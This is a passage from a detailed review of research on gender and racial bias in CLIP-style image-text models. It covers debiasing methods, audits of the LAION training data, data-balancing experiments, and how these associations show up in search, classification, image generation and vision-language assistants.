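The projection alone, the closest equivalent of the 2016 method, made the gap slightly wider. For a different version of CLIP, Chuang and colleagues report that the projection widened the gap from 6.4 to 25.0 points. But the three figures for that result (61.4, 86.4 and 25.0) exactly match those for the large model on a test about birds, so one set is probably a copying mistake.

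Averaging worked best here, possibly because it doesn't need an estimate of the gender direction. The average lies halfway between the male and female captions however they differ. But this result comes from only one task, which concerns hair colour rather than occupations.

Search results give a more direct measure of gender skew. Chuang and colleagues ran neutral queries such as "a photo of a smart person" on FairFace. In a smaller version of CLIP, the calibrated projection lowered gender MaxSkew from 0.206 to 0.102, or from roughly a 61–39 split to 55–45. In the large version, MaxSkew fell only from 0.206 to 0.200. Al Sahili and colleagues also found that the method reduced gender skew most in OpenAI's smaller model.

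Finally, they applied the calibration to the captions that guide Stable Diffusion, an image generator. For 20 professions left out of the calculation, the average distance between the male and female captions fell from 0.54 to 0.16. The pictures changed less, but human raters did find that the more common gender's share of the pictures for a profession fell from about 83% to 76%, which is still far from an even split.

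### What the modality gap does to a gender direction

Chuang and colleagues find gender by comparing captions, but CLIP compares captions with photographs, which lie in a separate region of the space. The separation itself need not prevent the method from working. Let t be the vector of a neutral caption, and let m and w be the vectors of photographs of a man and a woman that are otherwise alike. The bias is the difference between two scores:

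t·m − t·w = t·(m − w)

If the modality gap shifts every photograph by the same amount, the shift cancels out in m − w. Removing a gender direction found from captions may still not remove the bias if m − w points in a different direction from the difference between male and female captions. For example, if t = (0.2, 0.3, 0.8) and m − w = (0.1, 0.1, 0), the bias is 0.02 + 0.03 = 0.05. If male and female captions differ only in the first number, setting that number to zero in t leaves a bias of 0.03. The caption would then look neutral when compared with other captions but still favour photographs of men.

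An experiment by Trager and colleagues suggests that differences between the vectors of photographs can at least be useful when added to the vectors of captions. The task was to find photographs of one particular item of clothing from a sentence such as "a person wearing this shirt sitting on a couch". They started with the vector for the sentence about an ordinary shirt, added the average vector of a few photographs of the particular shirt, and subtracted the average vector of photographs of shirts in general. This raised the score from 17.6 to 37.0, on a scale where 100 means that the right photograph always comes first. Without the subtraction, which cancels whatever the photographs have in common, the score was only 22.1.

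Using text vectors in place of image vectors works much less well. Zbinden's image generator relied on a small network that converted text vectors into image vectors. Without it, a standard measure of the difference between generated and real pictures rose from 65.9 to 124. So adding or removing the difference between two vectors is safer than replacing a whole vector.

The SIMAT results are consistent with this, since arithmetic improved when extra training shrank the gap. But that training also spread the vectors out more evenly, which may have helped. None of this tests gender directly. Zhang and colleagues found different gender associations in CLIP's image and text encoders, which is a reason to doubt that a gender direction computed from captions will match the one in photographs.

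### Training a prompt instead of finding a direction

In *A Prompt Array Keeps the Bias Away*, Berg, Hall and colleagues (2022) placed two artificial word vectors in front of every query and trained them without changing the rest of CLIP. They chose this over editing the embeddings directly because Gonen and Goldberg had shown that hard debiasing leaves words clustered by gender.

The training uses a second network, called an adversary, which predicts a person's gender from their photograph's similarity scores for neutral queries such as "a photo of a friendly person". Training alternates between improving the adversary's predictions and changing the artificial words to make those predictions worse. If the adversary does no better than chance, the scores no longer reveal gender. But giving every photograph the same score would also achieve this, so Berg and colleagues added CLIP's usual contrastive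 loss on captioned photographs to preserve the model's ability to match images and text.

| Training of the artificial words | Gender skew on FairFace | Searches with the right photograph in the top five |
|---|---|---|
| None (original CLIP) | 0.233 | 85.9% |
| Contrastive loss only | 0.247 | 90.6% |
| Adversary only | 0.073 | 64.2% |
| Both | 0.113 | 88.5% |

Training with both cut the skew by about half, from roughly 63–37 to 56–44. Search accuracy seems to have improved as well, but the contrastive training used photographs from the same collection as the search test. Contrastive training alone is the fairer baseline, and compared with it, reducing the bias lowered accuracy by about two points.

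The bias became much worse when Berg and colleagues changed more of the model by training layers of the text encoder against the adversary. The skew rose to 0.691, close to the maximum of ln 2 (0.693) for two genders, so almost all of the top 1,000 photographs for a typical query showed the same gender. This may be because the training rewards any change that makes the adversary wrong, which can include reversing an association instead of erasing it.

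The artificial words also worked less well on new photographs. Words trained on FairFace reduced the skew on UTKFace by 37%, compared with 69% on FairFace. On a second measure, which gives more weight to the top of the ranking, they increased the bias on UTKFace by 17%.

Berg and colleagues also tried WEAT, with captions as the target groups and photographs of men and women as the attributes. The effect size had opposite signs on FairFace and UTKFace, and small changes in the captions' wording could change its sign on either dataset. The researchers suggest that this is because WEAT was meant for single words, and they recommend ranking measures such as MaxSkew instead.

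This is a good reason to distrust a WEAT score based on one caption template and one set of photographs. But MaxSkew looks more consistent partly because it can't be negative, so it can't show that an association has reversed. MaxSkew's size also depends heavily on the photographs, as in Zhang and colleagues' tests.

### Several gender directions in photographs

Another approach changes individual entries in the vectors. Berg and colleagues compared their prompts with CLIP-clip, which deletes the entries most closely related to gender. With enough deletions, CLIP-clip reduced the skew by 69%, but accuracy on ImageNet dropped from 68.1% to 64.6%. A later method, SFID, finds the 100 of 512 entries in each vector that best predict gender and replaces them with averages from photographs where gender is hard for a classifier to predict.

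One reason to doubt this approach is that CLIP's loss depends only on dot products, which don't change when all the image and text vectors are rotated together. Rotation mixes the vectors' entries, so the loss doesn't require gender to occupy particular ones.

Dachuan Zhao, Weiyue Li and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate*, found several problems with SFID. Of the 100 entries that best predicted gender, 37 were also among the 100 that best predicted race, compared with about 20 expected by chance, so overwriting the gender entries could damage information about race. The best entries for gender also differed between photograph collections, and FairFace and FACET had only 40 of 100 in common.

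Their alternative, Subspace Projection Debiasing (SPD), removes directions instead of entries. It trains a simple classifier to predict gender from the image vectors, removes the direction the classifier relies on, trains a new classifier on what is left, and repeats. If the rows of U are the removed directions, each image vector x becomes

x − UᵀUx + UᵀUx̄

where x̄ is the average vector of photographs whose gender is hard to predict. The last term is the same for every photograph, so it reveals nothing about anyone's gender. Its purpose is to keep the edited vectors close to those of ordinary photographs.

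To see what information remained, Dachuan Zhao and colleagues trained new classifiers on the edited FairFace vectors:

| Change to the image vectors | Accuracy for gender | Accuracy for race | Accuracy for age group |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.7% | 71.4% | 60.2% |
| SFID, 100 entries overwritten | 94.0% | 71.3% | 59.9% |
| SPD, 1 direction removed | 92.9% | 71.4% | 60.2% |
| SPD, 5 directions removed | 67.7% | 71.5% | 60.1% |
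| SPD, 10 directions removed | 59.3% | 71.5% | 59.8% |

Removing one gender direction barely affects how well the classifier predicts gender. Gonen and Goldberg found much the same for word embeddings after hard debiasing. Removing ten gender directions hides most of the gender information while preserving information about race and age. Removing ten age directions, however, lowered the accuracy for gender to 55.5%, where guessing would give 50%.

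These results don't rule out a main gender direction. One direction could account for much of the difference between photographs of men and women, as Kresin and colleagues found for gendered word pairs, while the remaining directions still contain enough information for a classifier to predict gender.

Gender information that remains in a photograph's vector is also less clearly a fault than in the vector for "nurse", a word that ought to be neutral. If a photograph shows a woman, CLIP needs that information to match it to a search for "a woman on a bicycle". The remaining information becomes a bias when it affects the results of gender-neutral searches.

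In the search tests, how well a classifier could recover gender was a poor guide to how much the gender skew of the results fell. In one version of CLIP, SFID lowered the skew of searches with neutral captions from 0.172 to 0.074, even though a classifier could still recover gender almost perfectly. Dachuan Zhao and colleagues removed five directions and reached 0.070. The difference between the two methods is much smaller than the variation between repeated runs, which was about 0.06 for both.

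## Whether the associations come from the web data

The usual explanation for gender bias in word embeddings and image-text embeddings is that both learn stereotypes from what people publish. This could mean that the data are skewed, that models reproduce the skew, or that models amplify it. Audits clearly show that captioned web images are skewed, and a comparison across more than 2,000 words gives good evidence that CLIP reproduces much of the skew. There is less evidence that CLIP amplifies it.

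### Who appears in the captioned images

OpenAI has not published CLIP's training data, so researchers mostly study LAION-400M, a public collection of similar size that other groups have used to train their own versions of CLIP. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Leander Girrbach and colleagues labelled the people in all 376 million image-text pairs that they could still download. They used an object detector to draw boxes around people and dropped boxes with a side shorter than 30 pixels, because gender is hard to judge at that size. This left 199.9 million boxes in 107.5 million images.

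To label gender, the researchers had three vision-language assistants sort a sample of 3 million boxes into female, male, mixed and unclear. They kept 100,000 boxes that the assistants agreed on (for some of the "mixed" ones, only two of the three did). They trained a SigLIP model on most of these boxes, then used it to label the whole collection. The model was right for 97.2% of the held-back boxes, and it matched human labels for 95% of people in one outside collection and 90% in another.

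Two people also checked 648 of the images. The model never labeled someone male whom the checkers had labeled female, or the reverse. The disagreements were about people whose gender the checkers found unclear and about small figures in the background. The race labels are less certain. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the model and the checkers scored 0.64, but the two checkers scored only 0.65 with each other.

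When a person was mostly hidden, the model sometimes based its gender label on clothing. If it labels someone a woman because of a nurse's uniform, some of the stereotype in the count comes from the labelling rather than the images. The model's labels closely match people's, which suggests that this is rare.

About 42% of the boxes show men and 35% show women. Only 17% of the images with people show both, so most of these images pair a caption with only one gender. The totals alone can't explain why models differ, because Girrbach and colleagues found a similar mix in Conceptual 12M, and models trained on that dataset had the weakest associations in the regression by Ghate and colleagues.

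The words in the captions also differ by gender. For each of 63 crime-related words, Girrbach and colleagues collected the images whose captions contained it and compared the people shown with those in the whole dataset. Men's share was 57% higher than in the whole dataset. The share of people labelled Middle Eastern was 206% higher and the share labelled Black was 51% higher, while the share labelled White was 22% lower. Some matches are not accusations, since the list includes "battery", "conviction" and "prosecution", which have other meanings or could describe a lawyer. Among captions with an emotional tone, 33% of those for men were negative, compared with 21% of those for women. This fits Ghate and colleagues' finding that most CLIP models place women closer to pleasant things.

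Two smaller audits had similar results. One of them, *Unmasking LAION-5B* (Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar, 2026), examined 79,902 faces from LAION's larger successor. One program classed 57% to 61% of the faces as male, and another classed more than 70% as male. Women were over-represented among people in their twenties, and men among older people. Angry expressions were more common on men and happy ones on women, but the program that classified expressions is right only about two-thirds of the time on its standard test and may itself reflect stereotypes.

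Garcia, Hirota and colleagues (2023), in *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets*, avoided this problem by having people do the labelling. Three workers labelled each of 35,347 people in Google's Conceptual Captions, another set of web images, and all three agreed on gender for 92.5% of them. Men made up 63.6% of the people. The workers described 43% of the women and 21% of the men as posing, and 5% of the women and 27% of the men as doing sports.

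### Predicting CLIP's associations from its data

A skew in the data could still have little effect on a model, so Girrbach and colleagues compared LAION-400M with CLIP models trained on it, one word at a time. They used a list of words for social roles and occupations, such as "sailor" and "client", from a study of online image search, and a second list that included more general terms. They kept words that appeared in at least 100 captions, which left 2,261 from the first list and 356 from the second.

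Each word then got two scores. The data score is the percentage that show women among images whose captions contain the word and that show people of only one gender. The model score is the difference between the word's average cosine similarity with photographs of women and its average with photographs of men, divided by the spread of all those similarities. If the associations come directly from the data, words that appear mostly with images of women should have model scores that lean female.

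The associations largely come from the web data. The correlation between the two scores was 0.84 when the test photographs came from LAION-400M, and 0.75 and 0.80 with two other sets, one of them made up of artificial faces. R², the square of the correlation, was 0.71, 0.57 and 0.64; it is the share of the variation in one score that a straight line fitted to the other accounts for. The pattern held for 12 CLIP models but was weaker for the second list of words, perhaps because adjectives often appear in captions that have nothing to do with people.

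The same method worked for Stable Diffusion. For each word, the researchers generated 100 single-person pictures and counted the women. R² was 0.64 for one version of Stable Diffusion and 0.63 for another, although both were trained on parts of LAION-5B rather than LAION-400M.

Girrbach and colleagues summarise these results by writing that co-occurrence predicts 60% to 70% of the gender bias in the models. This percentage is R², the share of the variation in bias between words that co-occurrence predicts. It would not change if CLIP shifted every occupation equally towards men, beyond what the data warranted. Removing the co-occurrences would not necessarily remove 60% to 70% of the bias either, because words that often appear with women may also appear with kitchens, close-ups or smiles, and a model could learn the same association from those.

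Fitting a curve instead of a straight line raised R² by only one to three points, so most of the remaining 30% to 40% of the variation must have other causes. Girrbach and colleagues suspect indirect links, in which a word picks up a gender from other words that often appear with it. The fit was also poor within narrow groups of words. Nearly all of 59 crime words leaned male in both the data and CLIP, but how far a crime word leaned in the data barely predicted how far it leaned in the model.

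### Why counting works better with pictures

Bolukbasi and colleagues had warned against explaining word embeddings by simple counts. "Male nurse" is a more common phrase than "female nurse", so a straight line fitted to counts of such phrases would have predicted that "nurse" is associated with men, when the embeddings associate it with women.

This problem largely doesn't affect captioned images because the photograph shows the person's gender. In an invented set of 100 photographs of nurses, 85 show women and 15 show men. Six captions contain "male nurse", two contain "female nurse" and the rest contain only "nurse". Among the captions that mention gender, male nurses outnumber female nurses three to one, but 85% of the nurses in the photographs are women. CLIP trains on each caption paired with its picture, so the count from the photographs is closer to what the model learns from.

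People writing captions still tend to leave out what everyone assumes. Garcia and colleagues found that CLIP ranked the right caption among its top five for 54.1% of photographs of people with darker skin and 50.6% of those with lighter skin. They suggest this is because people often mention dark skin in a description but rarely mention light skin. Someone who audited only the captions would therefore misjudge who is in the pictures.

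Direct counts thus explain more in CLIP than Bolukbasi et al.'s example would suggest. Indirect patterns, which they used to explain the position of "nurse" in word2vec, may still account for part of what the linear fit leaves unexplained.

### Training on balanced data

The best test of whether the data cause the associations is to change the data and retrain. In *CLIP the Bias*, Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024) did this with more than 150 models, using Google's collection of web images. They estimated from each image and its text whether a man, a woman or an occupation was present, and selected image-text pairs so that gender and occupation were no longer correlated.

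The selection gives each pair a weight q between 0 and 1, the probability of keeping it. For every occupation, the weights must make the average of

q · (s − ½) · y

close to zero, where s is 1 if the pair shows a woman and 0 if it doesn't, and y is 1 if the occupation is present. If 80 pictures of nurses show women and 20 show men, keeping every man and a quarter of the women satisfies the condition, since 20 × ½ − 20 × ½ = 0. A similar condition evens out the number of men and women overall. The whole procedure discarded only about 10% of the data.

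Models trained on the balanced data had weaker associations between gender and occupation than models trained on the original data. On the original data, longer training made the associations stronger, as one would expect if the model was gradually learning them from the captions. When Alabdulmohsin and colleagues switched from one version of the data to the other partway through training, the strength of the associations depended on how much of the training had used balanced data, whichever version came last. The model's general tendency to favour "man" over "woman" for pictures without people instead depended on the most recent data, even if that data made up only the last 10% of training.

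Balancing did not remove the associations, however. In a longer experiment with SigLIP, the researchers repeatedly showed the model one photograph of a man and one of a woman and had it choose which showed, for example, a nurse. They recorded the gap between the two genders for the most uneven occupation:

| Test photographs | Original data | Balanced data |
|---|---|---|
| FairFace | 38.8 | 29.9 |
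| UTKFace | 38.2 | 33.7 |
| MIAP (everyday scenes) | 28.4 | 20.5 |

A gap of 38.8 points means that the model chose one gender about 69% of the time, and a gap of 29.9 means 65%. Balancing removed between 12% and 28% of the gap. This is much less than the 60% to 70% in the study of LAION-400M, but that study measured how well the data predict the order of thousands of words, not the effect of an intervention on the worst occupation.

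Some of the remaining gap probably comes from indirect links. A model could still associate pilots with men because cockpits look like machinery, and machinery appears with men elsewhere in the data. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues tried to break such links by also balancing related objects, such as computers and briefcases. This made the occupation results worse in the main experiments, probably because the selection couldn't satisfy so many conditions at once. The SigLIP models in the table also had these extra conditions, so balancing occupations alone might have worked better. Mistakes by the program that labelled gender and occupation would also leave some of the original correlation in place.

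After balancing, SigLIP's accuracy on ImageNet rose from 77.0% to 77.5%, and it became slightly better at matching photographs with captions. With ordinary CLIP and less carefully filtered data, balancing had improved classification but worsened caption matching.

### More data, larger models and different sources

If the associations come from the data, collecting more of the same data shouldn't remove them. In *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps*, Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) ran a hate-speech detector on 3.2 million captions from LAION-400M and 12.8 million from the larger LAION-2B-en, which has about 2 billion image-text pairs. The share of captions that the detector classed as hateful, aggressive or targeted at someone was nearly 12% higher in the larger set.

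They also had models trained on each set label portraits of faces as "human being" or with one of seven offensive labels. Models trained on the larger set chose "human being" half as often. They were twice as likely to label Black women as criminals and five times as likely to label Black men that way. Girrbach and colleagues describe a later study of 14 models by Birhane's team, in which more data made some large models label Black and Latino men as criminals more often but made some small ones do so less often. These studies concern race, so they apply to gender and occupations only by analogy.

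Al Sahili and colleagues tested gender as well, and varied the size of the model, the amount of data and its source. They gave each model photographs of people and recorded how often it chose a crime-related label. Their skew score is the difference between the rates for men and women, divided by the lower rate, so rates of 12% and 8% give 0.50. (It is unrelated to the MaxSkew score for search results, despite a similar name.) They used FairFace portraits and PATA, a set of 4,934 photographs of people in everyday scenes:

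| Training data | FairFace, small model | FairFace, large model | PATA, small model | PATA, large model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's, 400 million pairs | 1.19 | 0.23 | 1.09 | 0.20 |
| LAION, 400 million pairs | 0.45 | 2.18 | 1.86 | 3.10 |
| LAION, 2 billion pairs | 1.07 | 2.65 | 1.98 | 1.24 |

With the same model size and amount of data, models trained on LAION showed more gender skew than those trained on OpenAI's data in three of the table's four comparisons, and less racial skew in three of four. This settles the earlier uncertainty about gender skew, at least for this test. The paper's abstract states both results the other way round.

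Moving from 400 million to 2 billion pairs increased the gender skew in three of four cases. But on a test of words about warmth and friendliness, it fell in three of four cases, so the paper's claim that every measure became worse is wrong. Model size again had opposite effects with OpenAI's data and with LAION, except on PATA with 2 billion pairs.

A ratio can exaggerate such differences when the label is rare. The large OpenAI model gave a crime label to 13% of the FairFace portraits, and its LAION counterpart to 3%. If the skew scores reflect these labels alone, the rates for the two genders were about 11.7% and 14.3% in the first model, and 1.4% and 4.6% in the second. The gap is about three percentage points in both models, but the skew scores are 0.23 and 2.18.

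The same problem affects the comparison of remedies. Al Sahili and colleagues tried the calibrated projection of Chuang and colleagues, the trained artificial words of Berg and colleagues, and SANER, which adds a small trained layer that makes neutral captions equally close to their male and female versions. They applied only the projection to OpenAI's models. These are the gender skews on FairFace for models trained on 400 million pairs:

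| Model | Original | Projection | Artificial words | SANER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, small | 1.19 | 0.11 | not tested | not tested |
| OpenAI, large | 0.23 | 1.09 | not tested | not tested |
| LAION, small | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.71 | 0.21 |
| LAION, large | 2.18 | 0.12 | 2.23 | 2.84 |

The projection achieved the two largest reductions but made the large OpenAI model much worse. It also made crime labels more common. In the small OpenAI model, the share of portraits with one rose from 8% to 28%, so the model treated men and women more equally partly by labelling far more of both as criminals. In the large LAION model, the projection raised the skew between racial groups from 2.76 to 4.31. No remedy worked reliably across all data sources and model sizes.

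Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos also conclude that the data matter more than model size, but they measured mistakes on misleading pictures. One test was classifying hair colour in CelebA, where blond men are rare. In matched comparisons, a larger model raised accuracy on ImageNet by 2.6 points on average but lowered accuracy for the worst-performing group in CelebA by 0.6. Models with more training data tended to do better for that group (a correlation of 0.57). This need not contradict the results for LAION, because a model can learn to recognise blond men from more examples and still associate men with crime.

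Their most striking result for curated data, a gain of about 25 points, comes from a test with cars on misleading backgrounds. On CelebA, the scores for the same two datasets were 78.0% and 77.7%. The evidence that curation helps is therefore much weaker for gender than for misleading backgrounds.

### Reproduction and amplification

To show that a model amplifies a skew, researchers have to measure the data and the model on the same scale, because the two can fit closely whether the model amplifies the skew or only reproduces it. Suppose women appear in 80%, 50% and 20% of the training pictures for three occupations. An image generator that draws women 80%, 50% and 20% of the time reproduces the skew, and one that draws them 95%, 50% and 5% of the time amplifies it. Plotted against the training percentages, both generators' results lie on a straight line, so R² is 1 for both.

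The results for CLIP can't settle the question, because the data score is a percentage and the model score is a standardised difference in cosine similarity. Girrbach and colleagues found that the words most associated with men in the data leaned male in CLIP by more than a straight line would predict, and that words split evenly between men and women also tended to lean male. The second pattern could come from the test photographs, since anything that raises the scores of all the men's pictures shifts every word toward men.

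The comparison is fairer for Stable Diffusion, because both scores are percentages of women. Many words that appear mostly with women in the data still produced mostly pictures of men. This reversal looks more like a general skew toward men than an exaggeration of each stereotype.

Garcia and colleagues measured amplification directly in two captioning programs, one of which, ClipCap, uses CLIP's vectors. They hid words such as "woman" and "he" and trained a classifier to guess the person's gender from the rest of the caption. It was right for 76.7% of ClipCap's captions and about 74.0% of the original ones, where guessing would give 50%. Most of the skew was therefore already in the original captions, which people had written. ClipCap's increase of 2.7 points was larger than the variation between its repeated runs (1.8 points), but the other program's increase of 2.0 points was well within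 its own variation (3.7 points).

The evidence of amplification is stronger for word embeddings than for CLIP. Ethayarajh and colleagues measured gender associations in word2vec and its training text on the same scale, and found that the vectors exaggerated the associations of stereotyped words. None of these studies made the equivalent comparison for CLIP.

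## Whether the associations affect search, classification and generated output

A system that ranks or labels pictures by CLIP's cosine similarities passes the associations directly to its users. When engineers train another network on top of CLIP, the amount of bias in the vectors has so far poorly predicted the amount in the results. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found that association scores for word embeddings also mostly failed to predict the errors of systems trained on them. Most vision-language assistants also add a trained network to the image encoder. Studies from 2026 show that these assistants treat men and women differently, but none shows that the encoder is the cause.

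### Choosing among labels

CLIP classifies an image by choosing from a list of labels that the user writes. *Evaluating CLIP*, an OpenAI audit by Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues (2021), tested it on 10,000 FairFace portraits with 21 labels: 14 combinations of race and gender, three crime labels ("thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person") and four non-human labels, such as "gorilla". CLIP chose a crime label for 16.5% of the men and 9.8% of the women. It chose a non-human label for 4.9% of all portraits and about 14% of those of Black people.

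These figures depended on the list of labels, so whoever writes the list controls some of the harm. With the original labels, the model gave a crime or non-human label to 29.5% of people aged 10 to 19. Adding the label "child" cut this to 14.7% with the same model and portraits.

In a second test, Agarwal and colleagues used photographs of members of Congress, with 300 occupations as the possible labels, and kept every label whose probability passed a threshold. At 4%, the top labels for both sexes were sensible, such as "lawmaker" and "legislator". At 0.5%, "nanny" and "housekeeper" appeared for women, and "prisoner" and "mobster" for men.

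With 300 labels, an even spread would give each one 0.33%, so the lower threshold includes labels that CLIP scores only slightly above that. The two thresholds differ eightfold in probability, but at CLIP's temperature of 0.01 this is a difference in cosine similarity of only 0.01 × ln 8, or about 0.02. Many of the gender gaps measured in CLIP are about that large. Gaps of this size can change a longer list of labels even when they are too small to change the top one.

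A third test used labels that the image-recognition services of Google, Amazon and Microsoft had returned for the same photographs. CLIP attached "executive" and "doctor" more often to men, and "brown hair" and "blonde" more often to women. The only occupations it attached more often to women were "newscaster", "television presenter", "newsreader" and "judge". Everyone in the photographs had the same job, so employment statistics can't explain the difference, though hair and clothing might.

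### Ranking faces

An image search needs only a query, not a list of labels. In *Are Gender-Neutral Queries Really Gender-Neutral?* (2021), Jialu Wang, Yang Liu and Xin Wang studied queries that don't mention gender. *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models* (Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that women were under-represented in those search results, and also presents a much broader test of its own.

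Hamidieh and colleagues compiled 374 words on subjects such as crime, health, religion and occupation, a collection they call So-B-IT. They put each word into a query such as "a photo of a homemaker" and retrieved the 100 closest FairFace portraits from each of four CLIP models. To score the gender balance, they used entropy:

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

where p is the share of women among the 100 results. An even split scores 1, an 80–20 split scores 0.72, and results of a single gender score 0.

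Across the four models combined, occupations produced by far the most gender imbalance of any category. The evidence from word embeddings is also best for occupations. Some results depended on gender and race together. In OpenCLIP, a model trained on two billion pairs from LAION, more than half of the results for "homemaker" were Indian women. They would make up about 7% if every combination of race and gender in FairFace came up equally often.

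One of the four models was a version of CLIP that Berg and colleagues had debiased for gender. It had the least gender imbalance and the most racial imbalance. Hamidieh and colleagues conclude that removing one bias can worsen another. Their comparison can't isolate the effect of debiasing, though, because the original CLIP they tested used a different version of the image encoder.

Other direct uses of the cosine similarities have similar problems. Hall and colleagues found that CLIP recognises some objects better when they appear beside people of one gender, and *Bias Begets Bias* reported uneven scores for generated pictures of doctors and nurses.

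### Association scores and retrieved text

In *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models*, Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues (2025) examined how closely skew in search results follows the association scores, which the results alone cannot show. They tested two versions of CLIP and a similar model, BLIP-2. For images, they used portraits from the Chicago Face Database, whose subjects had stated their own race and gender. They blended faces within each group to make 1,000 images each of Asian, Black and White men and women.

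The researchers first gave each face an association score like the one Caliskan and colleagues had used for single occupations, but they replaced the gendered terms with 25 pleasant and 25 unpleasant words. A higher score means that the face lies closer to the pleasant words, which were placed in sentences such as "This is the word happy." For each face, the model then retrieved the 500 closest sentences, drawn from a vocabulary of about 20,000 words, and the researchers averaged the pleasantness ratings that people had given the retrieved words. If the association score predicts the search results, searches with higher-scoring faces should return words with higher average ratings.

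Within a group, the two measures tended to rise together, with an average rank correlation of 0.81. Ghate and colleagues ran seven more experiments, which swapped the roles of pictures and text or checked simpler cases, such as whether pleasant pictures retrieve pleasant words. The average over all 114 correlations was 0.83.

Some of this agreement is expected because both measures use cosines between a face and text. The association score uses a face's cosines with 50 sentences, and the search ranks its cosines with the whole vocabulary. The strength of the correlation still varied. In BLIP-2, it was only 0.51 and 0.53 when phrases for Asian men and Black men, respectively, were used to retrieve pictures.

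The correlations also don't measure a gap between men and women, because each one compares faces or phrases within a single group. The association scores differed far more by race than by gender. After standardisation, they averaged −1.43 for Black women and −1.31 for Black men, against 0.45 for White women and 0.44 for White men.

Ghate and colleagues found that association scores correlated more strongly with search results in the larger version of CLIP, and they warn that bias spreads more in larger models. However, a higher correlation means only that the score predicts the results better. Two models could retrieve equally skewed words and still have different correlations.

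### Systems that train on top of CLIP

Most assistants pass the image encoder's output to the language model through a small network trained for the purpose. In *From Global to Local*, Ramos, Hirota and colleagues (2025) tested whether bias in CLIP remains after this step.

The researchers began with 29 CLIP models that differed in size, training data and length of training. They chose ten with similar general accuracy but different amounts of bias, and built an assistant on each. They left CLIP and the language model, Phi-3, unchanged and trained only a two-layer network connecting them. All ten assistants were trained on the same captions, questions and answers, so they differed mainly in which CLIP model they used.

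Ramos and colleagues measured bias in CLIP in two ways. One was MaxSkew, the measure of imbalance in search results. The other compared how often CLIP ranked the right caption among its top five for different groups of people. If the rates are r₁ for men and r₂ for women, each becomes a share, p₁ = r₁/(r₁ + r₂) and p₂ = r₂/(r₁ + r₂), and the bias is

p₁ log(p₁/0.5) + p₂ log(p₂/0.5)

The formula gives 0 for equal rates and 0.004 for rates of 60% and 50%, whichever gender has the higher rate. The researchers applied the same formula to the quality of the assistants' answers and captions. They also measured how strongly those answers and captions depended on the person's gender or skin tone, compared with human-written ones.

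Pairing the measures before and after training gave 28 rank correlations across the ten models, most of them weak. The highest, 0.61 (p = 0.06), was between ethnicity in CLIP and skin tone in the assistants, so it didn't concern gender. None was significant at the 0.05 level, although one or two would be expected to be by chance. The direction of a gap didn't reliably carry over either. A CLIP model that did better on pictures of men could lead to an assistant that did better on pictures of women.

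This is limited evidence that nothing transfers. With ten models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship.

Ramos and colleagues suggest that training makes the assistants alike. The language model is fixed, so each small network has to produce vectors that the same language model can use. To test this, they listed each model's cosines between all pairs of pictures in a collection and compared the lists. The average similarity between two models' lists rose from 0.940 before training to 0.994 after.

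The vectors became more alike overall, but differences in gender could remain. Lists of mostly positive cosines resemble one another from the start, and a gender association in CLIP may be a cosine difference of only 0.02. A more informative test would compare how the ten sets of vectors separate men from women before and after training.

### Bias that differs between groups of pictures

Ramos and colleagues also found that "the bias of a CLIP model" may not be a single quantity. They sorted the pictures in PHASE, a collection of 4,614 captioned web images of people, into clusters of similar images. Five groups of at least 100 pictures appeared in all 29 models. The researchers then ranked the models by gender bias in caption search, first on the whole collection and then on each group:

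| Group of pictures | Rank correlation with the whole collection | p |
|---|---|---|
| Watermarked photographs | 0.59 | below 0.01 |
| Music | 0.29 | 0.12 |
| Walking | 0.16 | 0.41 |
| Sports | −0.01 | 0.95 |
| Guitars | −0.12 | 0.54 |

The model with the fourth-lowest bias on the whole collection had the highest bias on pictures with guitars. Groups this small give noisy estimates, which would weaken the correlations even if the models' true order stayed the same. But Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues had found a similar instability when they blurred backgrounds. A developer who picks the least biased model on a general test therefore can't assume it will be the least biased for a particular use.

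### How both results can be true

Ghate and colleagues compared faces within a model, while Ramos and colleagues compared different models. A correlation across models can detect a transfer of bias only to the extent that the models differ in bias. Suppose three CLIP models favour men by 4, 6 and 8 points on some test, and the assistants built on them favour men by 5.1, 4.9 and 5.0 points. The rank correlation is −0.5, even though every assistant favours men. Similarly, if every version of CLIP links nurses with women and every assistant inherits the link, a comparison across models may find no trend.

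The steps between the vector and the user also affect the outcome. In an assistant, the added network can discard some of the information in CLIP's vectors, and the language model adds associations it learned from text. The data used for later training can add more. Ramos and colleagues cite work on text models in which bias in that later data strongly affected the results, but bias from the original training did not.

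Removing bias from CLIP could therefore make an image search fairer but change an assistant very little. Image generators fall between these two cases, because text vectors guide the picture but another network generates it. The gender balance of Stable Diffusion's pictures follows its training data fairly closely.

### Changing only the face

In *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested five assistants with pictures that differ in little except the face. They started with eight photographs for each of six occupations, including nurse, doctor and chief executive. They used a Google image editor to make ten versions of each photograph, one for every combination of five racial groups and two genders, while keeping the clothes, pose and background, for a total of 480 pictures. The assistants were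 all from 2024 or 2025: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen3-VL-Plus, DeepSeek-VL2 and Llama 3.2 90B.

In the first task, the assistant saw two versions of one photograph and had to pick a person. It favoured men when asked who earns more, and women when asked whom the user would feel more comfortable approaching. Chen and colleagues showed each pair in both orders and dropped the 19% of comparisons in which the assistant refused or its choice changed with the order.

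Forced choices make small preferences look large. When Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the incomes of groups defined by race and gender, its choices between two groups split about 93 to 7 on average, which is 43 points from an even split. A model that slightly favors one face may choose it every time, so the 93% measures how consistent the preference is, not how large an income difference the model assumes.

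Two other tasks used one picture at a time. In one, the assistants chose a salary range and gave men higher salaries than women, by amounts that varied with the model. In the other, they recommended an exact salary from a portrait and a short biography, and the gender gaps were usually smaller than the racial gaps. The gender gaps varied with the occupation, and some of the largest were for chief executives.

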